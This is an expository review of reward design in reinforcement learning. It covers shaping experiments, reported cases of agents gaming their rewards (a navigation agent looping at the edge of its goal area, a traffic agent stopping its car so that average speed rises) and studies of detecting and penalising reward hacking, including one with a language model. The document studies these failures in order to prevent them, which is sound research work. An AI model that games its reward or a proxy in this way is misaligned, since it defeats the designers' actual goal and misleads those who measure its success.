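Yadav and colleagues fixed the reward by setting the angle to π (3.14 radians, or 180 degrees) everywhere outside the goal area and rewarding every change in this value, including the change on entering or leaving. An agent that leaves the area therefore loses whatever it has earned there by turning. The fix also removes an incentive to enter the area facing away. Under the original reward, an agent that did so could earn 3.14 by turning around, while an agent that entered facing the right way earned nothing for its angle.

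Yadav and colleagues describe the repaired term as a difference of potentials and cite the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The theorem does not strictly cover this term, because the formula leaves out the discount factor and does not set the potential to 0 at the end. The repair still prevents the exploit, and the remaining potential gives the agent an extra reason to finish close to the goal and facing the right way, as the designers want.

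### What the repair gained

Yadav and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with each reward and tested them in houses they had not seen before:

| Agent | Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (SPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained from scratch | ZER | 60.6% | 27.9% |
| Small network, trained from scratch | Repaired | 59.9% | 33.5% |
| Large network, pre-trained on images | ZER | 76.5% | 44.1% |
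| Large network, pre-trained on images | Repaired | 82.0% | 58.7% |

The small agent did not succeed more often with the repaired reward, but it took shorter routes. The large agent succeeded more often, and its path efficiency rose by 14.6 percentage points. This pattern makes sense if the loop mostly made the small agent waste steps but often kept the large one from finishing.

The training curves are more direct evidence of reward gaming. After about 300 million training steps with the ZER reward, the large agent's reward rose sharply, while its success rate and path efficiency in the test houses fell. With the repaired reward, both measures kept improving. Yadav and colleagues also show a route on which the agent repeatedly crosses the edge of the goal area. The table probably understates the damage, because Yadav and colleagues tested each agent at intervals during training and reported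 its results from the test with the highest success rate. For the agent that learned the loop, that test may have come before the worst of the decline.

They suggest that earlier researchers missed the loop because it appears only at a sufficient scale. Al-Halah and colleagues also trained for 500 million steps, but their network was much smaller and their agent found the goal in less than a third of attempts, so it had fewer chances to discover the reward available at the edge. ZSON and the original OVRL had also used the ZER reward by then. A flawed reward can therefore seem harmless until someone trains a more capable agent on it.

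### Back-and-forth movements under the same reward

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) still used the original ZER reward to train a navigation agent in *Think before Go*, which does not cite OVRL-v2. A vision-language model proposes a short-term plan, such as leaving the room, every 15 steps, and a smaller network chooses the movements. They report that the ZER reward makes agents prone to short back-and-forth movements and backtracking, especially in ambiguous corridors or after a wrong turn.

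Li and colleagues attribute the agent's walking back and forth to the lack of a penalty for unnecessary movement, and do not call it reward gaming. They are probably right, because this movement earns nothing away from the goal area. The agent has little incentive to hurry, since it loses only 0.01 per step, and a hundred wasted steps lose it 1, a tenth of the full success reward. It also succeeded in 93.4% of test runs before they changed the reward, so it can't often have been stuck in an endless loop. It had trained for about 20 million steps, far fewer than the 300 million after which Yadav and colleagues saw the exploit.

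Li and colleagues added one penalty for distance travelled and another for returning to places the agent had already visited, which they track on a grid of 25-centimetre cells:

| Added penalty | Success rate | Path efficiency (SPL) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.36% | 66.21% |
| Revisiting only | 91.62% | 70.62% |
| Distance only | 91.43% | 68.13% |
| Both | 94.00% | 71.15% |

Each penalty alone made the agent's routes more efficient but lowered its success rate by almost two percentage points, while combining the penalties improved both. The exact form of the revisiting penalty is unclear. In the main text, it accumulates each time the agent backtracks, but the formula in the appendix subtracts 0.02 from the reward when the agent steps onto visited ground and adds it back when the agent moves on to new ground.

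These penalties would not stop the agent from looping at the edge of the goal area. Each loop covers only half a metre, so the distance penalty would have to be about 6 per metre to cancel the 3.00 the agent earns per loop. The agent earns only 1 for each metre it gets closer to the goal, so with such a penalty it would do better to stay still than to walk more than a few metres.

Even smaller penalties can discourage movement early in training, when the agent seldom reaches the goal. Li and colleagues warn that the agent might then learn to do nothing, so they trained it on the ZER reward first and added the penalties once it was making steady progress towards goals. They also show one successful run of the finished system on a four-legged robot, but all the measurements above come from simulation.

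### A precaution on city streets

Some designers anticipate exploitation and try to prevent it. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to find their way through London, Paris and New York using Google Street View photographs. The agent moves between panoramas about 10 metres apart. When it comes within 100 metres of its goal, it receives a reward and a new goal.

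Because goals can be kilometres away, Mirowski and colleagues added early rewards that begin 200 metres from the goal:

early reward = goal reward × (200 − distance)/100

The early reward is zero at 200 metres from the goal and rises to the full goal reward at 100 metres. The agent can earn it only once at each panorama, and only while getting closer to the goal. Mirowski and colleagues say they added these conditions to keep the agent from collecting early rewards around the goal instead of going there.

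The conditions prevent the agent from earning rewards by standing still or pacing one street, but they leave a smaller loophole. An agent that walks straight towards the goal, passing panoramas at 190, 180 and so on down to 110 metres, collects early rewards worth 4.5 times the goal reward. It could then turn back without penalty and approach along another street to collect more rewards from new panoramas, though the supply of these is limited. Mirowski and colleagues do not report that their agents did this. They measured performance by goal rewards alone, so an agent that spent its time collecting early rewards would have scored badly.

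They also worried that the agent could take a different shortcut. Its network receives the previous reward as an input, so it could find the goal by moving wherever the rewards increase, without learning to read the description of the goal's location. It would then reach its goals in training but fail once the early rewards were gone. This is one reason they limited early rewards to the last stretch and relied mainly on a curriculum, which starts with goals within 500 metres and gradually adds more distant ones.

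### What the collected lists leave out

Researchers have gathered cases like these into public lists of specification gaming, which help designers recognise loopholes that others have already met. A well-documented case also shows that ordinary training can find a particular loophole. OVRL-v2 is especially useful because it includes a trace of the behaviour and a comparison with the repaired reward.

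However, the lists can't show how often intermediate rewards lead to exploitation, because they contain only striking failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. Estimating a rate would also require counting the agents that trained on similar rewards without exploiting them. For example, the DSADF and ERA papers report no exploitation, so those systems would not appear on such a list.

The lists also omit failures that designers fixed without much comment. Popov and colleagues describe all three of their failures in a single sentence of a paper mainly about learning algorithms.

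Most of these cases also come from simulations, where agents can practise for much longer than physical robots. The navigation agent's exploit became obvious after 300 million steps. At the block-stacking arm's speed of 20 steps per second, 16 robots would need about 11 days of non-stop practice to complete that many. A robot trained entirely on real hardware may therefore stop training before it finds such a loop, but a policy transferred from a simulator may already include it.

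## Experiments comparing sparse and shaped rewards

Designers accept the risk of such loops because they expect intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Researchers have tested this by training agents with and without the extra rewards and scoring them all on the task itself. The extra rewards help a great deal when they quickly and accurately reflect the quality of a choice, but they can slow or prevent learning when they arrive late, favor the wrong choices, or are too large or too small.

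### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the expected gain using the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent has to make before it gets accurate feedback on the first one. A task has a reward horizon of H steps if, at every state the best policy visits, looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best action, and the returns of good and bad choices differ enough, compared with their random variation, for the agent to tell them apart in a reasonable number of tries.

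If the cup task has only a success reward, the horizon must cover every step to the shelf, perhaps 40. Shaping with the ideal potential, Φ = V*, can reduce it to one step.

Laud and DeJong analyse a simple learner that tries every policy within the horizon. With four deterministic actions and a horizon of H steps, there are 4ᴴ policies. That is 4 policies for one step, 1,024 for five and about a million for ten. The learning time grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on how many states a good policy visits, but not on the total number of states. A shaping reward that shortens the horizon can therefore greatly reduce the practice needed.

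Most learners don't search this way, so Laud and DeJong also tested an ordinary one on a simulated two-legged walker. Each episode lasted about 30 actions, and the score was the distance walked. They took the best shaping reward from their earlier work and gave it after every action, or gave its average after every 5 or 15 actions:

| Shaping reward | Episodes before the walker averaged 11 metres |
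|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Immediate shaping made learning five times as fast as no shaping, and delaying the shaping reward removed much of the benefit. However, the delay also reduced the total reward. A walker that would have earned 1 after each of 30 actions, for a total of 30, earned only 6 when it received the average every 5 actions and 2 when it received the average every 15. The smaller total may explain some of the slowdown.

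### Necessary sub-goals that earn nothing

A later experiment kept the total reward the same. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained groups of agents to cross a grid with laser beams and reach the exits. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The agents have to get past the lasers to reach the exits, but the original reward gives them nothing for getting past the lasers.

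Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, and delayed it by zero to four steps in episodes of at most 28 steps. The agents could observe how long ago they had crossed, so they could in principle connect the reward with the crossing. They reached the exits most reliably when the reward was immediate, and did worse the longer it was delayed.

The crossing reward was nominally potential-based, but the potential as printed isn't 0 when an episode ends in a death or a time-out. Agents therefore keep the reward for crossing even if they never reach an exit. This weakens the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't weaken the result, because the score was the share of agents that reached an exit.

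Molinghen and Lenaerts compared five learning methods on a larger map with four agents and three lasers. Two of the methods, HAVEN and MASER, are designed to discover useful sub-goals by themselves. Without a reward for crossing, neither did better than a simpler method already known to fail on this map. With the reward, all five methods learned to bring every agent to an exit.

The likely reason is that both methods look for sub-goals in states from which the agent expects a high return. If no attempt gets past the lasers to the exit, crossing a laser never raises the expected return, so the methods can't identify it as a sub-goal. In this case, a designer who knows that a step is necessary can give the agent information it has no other way of getting.

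The location of rewards matters as well as their number. In a small grid with 101 possible moves, 3 of them rewarded, Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves. This raised the share of rewarded moves from 3.0% to 3.1%, but a randomly moving agent reached the goal less often because it had fewer ways to get there.

### Distances that point into an obstacle

A reward can be frequent and immediate but still mislead the agent. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that has to slide a ring down over a peg. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down next to the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first.

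Finishing may still be the best policy, even though this behaviour looks like reward gaming. Suppose the arm receives a penalty at each step equal to the ring's distance from its target in metres, and the episode ends when the ring is in place. If the ring lies 5 centimetres from the target with 400 steps left, leaving it there gives a total penalty of 0.05 × 400 = 20. Lifting it over the peg in 50 steps, without ever moving it more than 20 centimetres from the target, gives a total penalty of at most 0.2 × 50 = 10.

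The arm gets stuck anyway, because lifting the ring a little gives less reward than leaving it where it is. Only a nearly complete lift increases the reward, and training that makes small improvements to the current policy is unlikely to find one. The arm's policy is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, although a very different policy would do better. A potential-based version of the distance reward leaves the best policy unchanged but has the same weakness, because the arm still loses reward on the way up.

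ReLIC's agent avoided this problem by using path distance, but there is no equally simple map of the ways an arm can get a ring onto a peg.

Florensa and colleagues avoided distance rewards by training a simulated arm in reverse and rewarding it only for success. The arm started with the task already done, and short random movements produced new starting positions nearby. Once it succeeded reliably from those, training moved on to positions farther away. The arm learned to do two tasks from a wide range of distant positions. One was placing the ring, and the other, which was harder, was inserting a key, turning it 90 degrees, pushing it forward and turning it back.

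Without this curriculum, the same learner succeeded from about 10% of the starting positions in the ring task and 2% in the key task, all very close to the goal. In the ring task, the ring was already on the peg in 14% of the test positions.

Florensa and colleagues then added a penalty for distance to their own method. This hardly changed the results on the ring task but made the arm much worse at the key task. They explain that near the goal the arm can learn from the success reward without the penalty, while farther away distance is a poor measure of progress. The key has to turn and turn back, so a position close to the final one can still be several manoeuvres away from it.

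The distance term did little harm on the ring task, even though the paper uses that task as an example of a misleading distance. This is probably because of the reverse curriculum. By the time the arm practised with the ring beside the peg, it had already learned to slide the ring down from the top. The experiment shows that a distance term can damage a method that works without it, but not how much it harms an arm that always starts far away. The paper also reports these results only as learning curves, without numerical values.

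### Raw distance and change in distance

In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained an agent to follow written instructions for moving blocks, such as putting one block to the right of another. The agent sees the board from above and moves one block a step at a time. Other blocks may be in the direct path, and an average task takes about 15 steps.

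The agent first learned to imitate demonstrations. It then practised with a success reward, penalties for mistakes, and two shaping terms. One rewarded the change in distance to the goal. The other rewarded the agent for doing what the demonstration did in a similar position, which can lead it around an obstacle. The final error is the distance from the goal arrangement, measured in block widths:

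| Training | Mean final error |
|---|---|
| Imitation, then both shaping terms | 3.60 |
| Imitation, then change in distance only | 3.74 |
| Imitation, then demonstration term only | 4.33 |
| Imitation only | 4.65 |
| No training: the agent stops at once | 5.95 |
| Imitation, then raw distance as the entire reward | 8.36 |

Rewarding the change in distance clearly helped. But when Misra and colleagues replaced the whole reward with the negative distance to the goal, the agent ended up farther from it than if it had never moved.

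The learner maximises only the immediate reward, which makes the difference between the two forms unusually large. If the block is about six widths from its goal, good and bad moves both earn about −6 under the raw distance reward. The learner makes an action less likely when its reward is negative, so it discourages both moves almost equally. Under the other form, the good move earns a positive reward and the bad move a negative one. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the distance term, because the raw version also lacked the success reward. Each figure is the best of three runs.

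The agent still needed demonstrations. Without them, an agent rewarded for both the change in distance and success ended with an error of 5.45, only slightly better than doing nothing. Demonstrations for an eighth of the training tasks gave most of the benefit.

### Direct and potential-based rewards for a running robot

Learners that maximise the whole return can cope with either form, so the choice between them is less clear-cut. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on a simulated humanoid that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The basic reward was for matching those speeds, with penalties for falling, jerky movement and strain on the joints.

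Jeon and colleagues then added three reward terms that designers of walking robots often use, for an upright torso, a body height near 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot received these rewards on every time step for good posture. In the potential-based version, the same three measures served as potentials, so the robot received rewards only for improving its posture. They trained ten robots with each version and ten with the basic reward alone, then compared them on the basic reward.

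All three groups reached similar scores. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, while the direct-shaping group scored a little lower than the group without shaping. The groups differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946 for potential-based shaping, 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping.

The robots' gaits differed in a way the scores don't show. Without shaping, the robots tended to turn their legs inward, which probably kept them from falling early in training but later made them fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory, potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, so it presumably helped the robots avoid a gait that those trained without shaping had got stuck in.

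The direct reward also kept the robots close to the target height of 0.6 metres, which the designers had picked by hand. These robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres for the potential-based group. The potential-based reward let the robots depart from the target when another height worked better.

Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each reward term from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it. Robots trained with potential-based rewards performed similarly across the range. With large weights on direct rewards, the robots perfected their posture but ran worse, especially when the reward was for an upright torso, since a runner has to lean into turns.

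The theorem doesn't strictly cover this potential-based reward, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula, as designers of plain progress rewards do. They had found that training was unstable with it. Leaving it out in effect adds a direct reward, scaled by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a torso potential with a weight of 1 adds a direct reward with a weight of 0.01, compared with 5 in the direct version. Even at ten times the normal weights, the figures are only 0.1 and 50. This difference probably explains much of the robustness, and it suggests that leaving out the discount does little harm when the robot has no goal state to hover beside.

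### The scale and offset of a potential

Other learners are much more sensitive to the numbers in a potential. Müller and Kudenko showed with the ideal potential that a learner's initial Q-values can determine whether shaping helps at all. They also showed that making the potential larger or smaller can't correct a mismatch with these Q-values in tasks with a goal. With a success reward of 1 and initial values of 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. If it goes above 1, reaching the goal earns a negative reward, and if it goes below 0, ending the episode without success earns a positive one.

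Adding a constant to the potential works better. If the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final one, the reward on every step before the last changes by b. The right shift is

b = (1 − γ)·(initial Q-value) − (usual reward per step)

With this shift, an action that raises the potential enough looks better to the agent than an untried one, and an action that lowers the potential looks worse.

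Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid with a success reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and initial values of −1, 0 or 1, for which the correct shifts are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step. In each case, only the agents with the correct shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps. The others made no visible progress, although the potential measured the distance to the goal perfectly and the shifts differed by only a twentieth of the success reward.

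The exact shift mattered less with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and every step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed. According to the formula, the shift should be about 1 to cancel the penalty for each step, and this value gave the best results. A shift of 0 also worked, but the other values Müller and Kudenko tried did not solve the task reliably.

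In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Shifts of zero or below made learning faster than no shaping did, and their exact size hardly mattered. With any positive shift, the agent dropped the pole almost immediately. It may have learned to fail because a positive shift adds a large reward at the end of an episode, and in this task an early ending means failure.

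### Sub-goals chosen by people

The size of a sub-goal reward matters in the same way, but designers also have to decide where to put the sub-goals. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked non-experts to choose them. Ten participants each marked two sub-goals for a walk through four connected rooms and two for steering a ball around obstacles. Five others described in words how to teach a robot arm to pick up an object and move it. All five named the same two steps: reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the object, and grasping it.

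The potential rose by a fixed amount each time the agent reached the next sub-goal, and stayed there. Okudo and Yamada compared this with randomly placed sub-goals, with no shaping, and with a simpler potential that was positive only while the agent was at a sub-goal. The table shows how much training the agents needed to finish the rooms in 50 steps, finish the ball task in 1,000 steps, and succeed in 60% of attempts with the arm:

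| Sub-goals | Four rooms (episodes) | Ball (episodes) | Robot arm (training rounds) | Robot arm, final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 35.9 | 63.7 | 75.1 | 73% |
| Random | 37.7 | 72.4 | 175 | 53% |
| None | 53.9 | 101 | 110 | 63% |
| Chosen by people, simpler potential | 376 | 92.0 | 189 | 51% |

In the first two tasks, random sub-goals worked almost as well as the ones people chose. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% of the random sub-goals in the rooms task and about 20% in the ball task lay on a best route. None did in the arm task, where random sub-goals appear to have slowed learning, so human knowledge helped most there.

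The simpler potential used the same human sub-goals, but learning took more than ten times as long in the four rooms. With it, an agent receives a reward for entering a doorway and loses that reward when it walks into the next room. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so a reward can be safe in this sense and still make learning much slower.

The evidence for the smaller differences is mixed. In the rooms, Okudo and Yamada found no significant difference between human sub-goals and no shaping, probably because their test included the simpler potential, whose results varied enormously. If the runs are treated as independent, the gap of 18 episodes is about ten times its standard error. They trained the arm only ten times with each method. Human sub-goals were significantly better there than random ones and the simpler potential at the 60% mark, but not significantly better than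 no shaping.

In both navigation tasks, the best increase in potential per sub-goal was a hundredth of the success reward (0.01 for a success reward of 1, and 100 for one of 10,000). In the four-rooms task, where the success reward was 1, an increase of 1 per sub-goal could make learning worse. The potential after two sub-goals would be 2, which is twice the success reward and well outside the limits that Müller and Kudenko derive.

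### Fading out the distance reward

If a distance reward is useful mainly at the start, the designer can remove it later. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, tried this with robots that had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar simulated building. The robots received 2.5 for success, lost 0.01 per step and earned a progress reward for getting closer to it along the shortest walkable path. In half of the cases, the progress reward shrank steadily to zero over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps.

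One robot could only drive straight or turn on the spot. The other two could also drive in curves, with 6 or 15 actions to choose from. The speed score is 100 if a robot always succeeds and takes the fastest possible route:

| Robot | Progress reward | Success rate | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the spot | Kept | 94.2% | 65.8 |
| Turns on the spot | Faded out | 94.0% | 66.0 |
| Drives in curves, 6 actions | Kept | 93.2% | 82.2 |
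| Drives in curves, 6 actions | Faded out | 98.8% | 88.9 |
| Drives in curves, 15 actions | Kept | 94.4% | 81.4 |
| Drives in curves, 15 actions | Faded out | 95.8% | 86.0 |

None of the robots needed the progress reward by the end, and the two that could drive in curves did better without it. With 6 actions, about 28 more of the 497 test runs succeeded without it. The reported margins of error match the variation expected between test runs, so they don't measure how much the results would differ if Yokoyama and colleagues retrained the same robot.

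Yokoyama and colleagues say the gain arises because the progress reward favours the shortest route, while a robot that can drive in curves is often faster on a slightly longer one. This can't be the whole explanation, because undiscounted progress rewards add up to the same total on every route. The preference for short routes must come from discounting, which makes early progress worth more, or from the way the robots learn.

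The progress reward was kept at the start because a robot that seldom succeeds would otherwise do best by stopping, which ends the episode and avoids the step penalty. A search of 100 steps incurs a total penalty of 1, so with a success reward of 2.5, searching is worthwhile only if the robot succeeds more than 40% of the time. An untrained robot succeeds far less often than that, but a trained one succeeds far more often, so it keeps searching after the progress reward has disappeared.

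### Adding other terms later

Designers want to keep some extra rewards because they describe how the agent should behave, such as a robot driving smoothly or saving energy on the way to its goal. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, trained agents in two stages. The first stage used only the task reward, including any shaping that helped the agent learn the task. The second added the rewards for behaviour.

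The experiments compared two-stage agents with agents trained on the full reward from the start, using two learning algorithms on 15 standard control tasks with a penalty for large movements. The two-stage agents did as well or better in almost all cases. In tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run, some of the agents trained on the full reward from the start hardly learned the task and got most of their reward by avoiding large movements. The two-stage agents learned to run first and then to reduce their large movements.

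Freitag and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated mobile robot that received a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and smaller rewards for driving smoothly, keeping a steady speed and staying near a planned path. The two-stage training helped more as the weight on those three smaller rewards increased. With one of the two algorithms, the robot's success rate stayed high at every weight they tried.

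The benefit came mostly from what the agent had learned in the first stage. When Freitag and colleagues reset the neural network between stages in three of the control tasks, performance dropped sharply. Deleting the recorded experience made little difference in those tasks but considerably hurt performance in the robot task. Adding the new reward terms gradually worked no better than adding them all at once. However, Freitag and colleagues also cite work by Pathare and colleagues on automated trucks, in which a three-stage version was largely ineffective.

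Staging and fading solve different problems. Fading out a distance reward removes the incentive to exploit it, because the agent finishes training on a reward without that term. Staging ends with the full reward, which has the same best policy regardless of the order in which the terms were added. At the highest weight, the mobile robot could earn up to 3 per step from its behaviour terms, so 34 steps of perfect driving would be worth more than arriving. If driving around without arriving were the best policy, a staged agent could still learn it with enough training.

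### When the success reward is enough

An agent can do without dense rewards once it succeeds often enough to learn from success alone. As a practical rule, Florensa and colleagues trained the arm mainly from positions where it succeeded in 10% to 90% of attempts. It had too few successes to learn from below that range and little left to learn above it.

A learner like EmboMatrix's compares the attempts within a group. Suppose each group has eight attempts and only success is rewarded. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of the groups contain a success, and the agent learns nothing from the rest. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 57% of the groups contain one.

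An agent can reach this range by starting near the goal, as Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm did, or by learning from demonstrations first, as in ERA and *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*.

A success reward alone is not always enough, though, even for an agent that already succeeds fairly often. After imitation, it produced most of the gain for ERA's robot arm but did nothing for ERA's household agent, which already succeeded on almost half of its tasks. Misra and colleagues' agent also benefited from a distance term after learning from demonstrations. Credit assignment remains a problem on long tasks, even with a reasonable success rate.

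A designer can therefore test whether an agent still needs its dense rewards by training two copies further, one with those rewards and one without, and comparing how often each completes the task. If the copy without them improves just as quickly, the dense rewards are no longer helping but still carry risks. On a physical robot, this test still requires a reliable way to detect success, and a learned reward model used for that purpose can make mistakes.

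## Experiments measuring proxy reward against task success

Measuring each agent's return on both the proxy and the true reward can reveal gaming that a success rate alone would hide. An unskilled agent scores low on both, while an agent that games its reward scores high only on the proxy.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares proxy reward with task success in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the agent drives some of the cars on a road full of simulated human drivers. In the epidemic environment, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules. In the other two, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes and plays River Raid, a video game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

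Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these environments. Some give the right measures the wrong weights, some use the wrong measures, and one covers only part of the road. Few resemble sub-goal or proximity rewards, but like those rewards, they let an agent gain more on one measure than it loses on another.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
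|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
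| River Raid | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

The two right-hand columns show what happened as Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually collected more proxy reward. With five of the nine proxies, they also collected less true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

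In the traffic environment, for example, small networks let their car merge onto the highway from a side road, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car permanently on the side road. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commuting time also rose because the stopped car never arrived. The smaller networks showed no sign of this behaviour, so a designer who tested only those would have approved the reward.

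Pan and colleagues also varied the agent's ability in other ways. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Giving the epidemic agent better information through more testing for infections slightly lowered its true reward. In River Raid, longer training on the proxy with the wrong weights first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although a larger network had not lowered it with that proxy. A reward can therefore pass one test of this kind and fail another. Similarly, the loop at the edge of the goal area in image-goal navigation appeared only with a large network and long training.

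Whether the diabetes case counts as a failure depends on the choice of true reward. The larger network gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment. Later studies of this environment swap the two rewards, using health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

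### Warning signs before and after training

Pan and colleagues tested whether agents game a proxy only when it has little to do with the true reward. They calculated the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs, once for an agent very early in training and once for the agent with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agent but still clearly positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward had dropped. Only one of the traffic proxies had a negative correlation. A designer therefore cannot rule out gaming by checking that the two rewards usually rise together.

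The study also tested detectors meant to catch gaming without measuring the true reward. Each detector compared an agent's choices of action with those of a trusted policy that a person had judged acceptable. Its score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88.1% in the epidemic environment but 57.1% on one of the traffic proxies. Another scored 88.9% on a different traffic proxy but 45.2% in the epidemic environment. No detector was reliable on every task, though each figure comes from only 10 to 23 policies.

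### A definition based on a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also defines reward hacking relative to a trusted policy, called the reference policy. A policy trained on the proxy counts as hacking only if its true return is lower than the reference policy's. The proxy must also correlate positively with the true reward, with correlation r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

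The definition suits tasks for which a reasonable policy already exists. It is less useful when the trusted policy never succeeds, as with a robot arm that has never put a cup on a shelf, because the success reward is then always 0 and its correlation with any proxy reward is undefined.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true return:

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·D)]

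Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. It is calculated by dividing the share of time the new policy spends on each state and action by the trusted policy's share, averaging these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything that the trusted policy has no chance of doing.

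For example, let r = 0.6, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.8. If the proxy gain is 0.9 and D = 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.17. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of D = 4, the bound falls to about −1.17, so the policy may be much worse than the trusted one. The proxy gain cannot exceed √D, so at r = 0.6 the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than 80% of that maximum.

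### Keeping the agent's visits close to the trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues base a remedy, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), on the bound. The agent maximises its proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √D. They estimate D by training a second neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the trusted policy.

A common alternative in training language models is to penalise differences in the actions a policy chooses in each state. This may not be enough in the cup task. Suppose that when the hand is beside the cup, the trusted arm has a 10% chance of grasping it on each step, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The probabilities differ by only nine percentage points, but the average wait grows from 10 steps to 100 if the episode is long enough. A penalty on visits accounts for the whole wait.

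Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes environments, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to the robot. They also trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows true returns, with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands:

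| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not tested |

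Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the trusted policy in all five environments. With the penalty on visits, it did better than the trusted policy in all four environments where the two penalties differ. In the diabetes environment, it closed about 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but only 11% in the epidemic environment.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with several penalty weights and reported the weight that gave the highest true return. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight this way.

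### When no penalty weight works

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether a suitable penalty weight exists. Its grid-world experiments compared a safe policy, a policy that games the reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. A weight is suitable if the good policy scores higher than the other two on proxy return minus the weighted penalty, and in many cases no weight met this condition.

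In a made-up example, the safe policy is the trusted one, so it has no penalty, and its proxy return is 0. The good policy has a proxy return of 1 at a distance of 1 from the trusted policy, and the gaming policy has a proxy return of 3 at a distance of 2. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty weight is below 1, and beats the gaming one only if the weight is above 2, so no weight makes it the best of the three. If the gaming policy were at a distance of 4, any weight between 0.67 and 1 would work. The penalty therefore works only if gaming is much further from the trusted policy than good behaviour is. An arm that learns to place a cup for the first time also departs from the trusted policy, so the penalty may discourage that too.

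### Two later comparisons

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested ORPO again in the same five environments. Its own method, max-min optimisation, trains the agent to maximise the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy.

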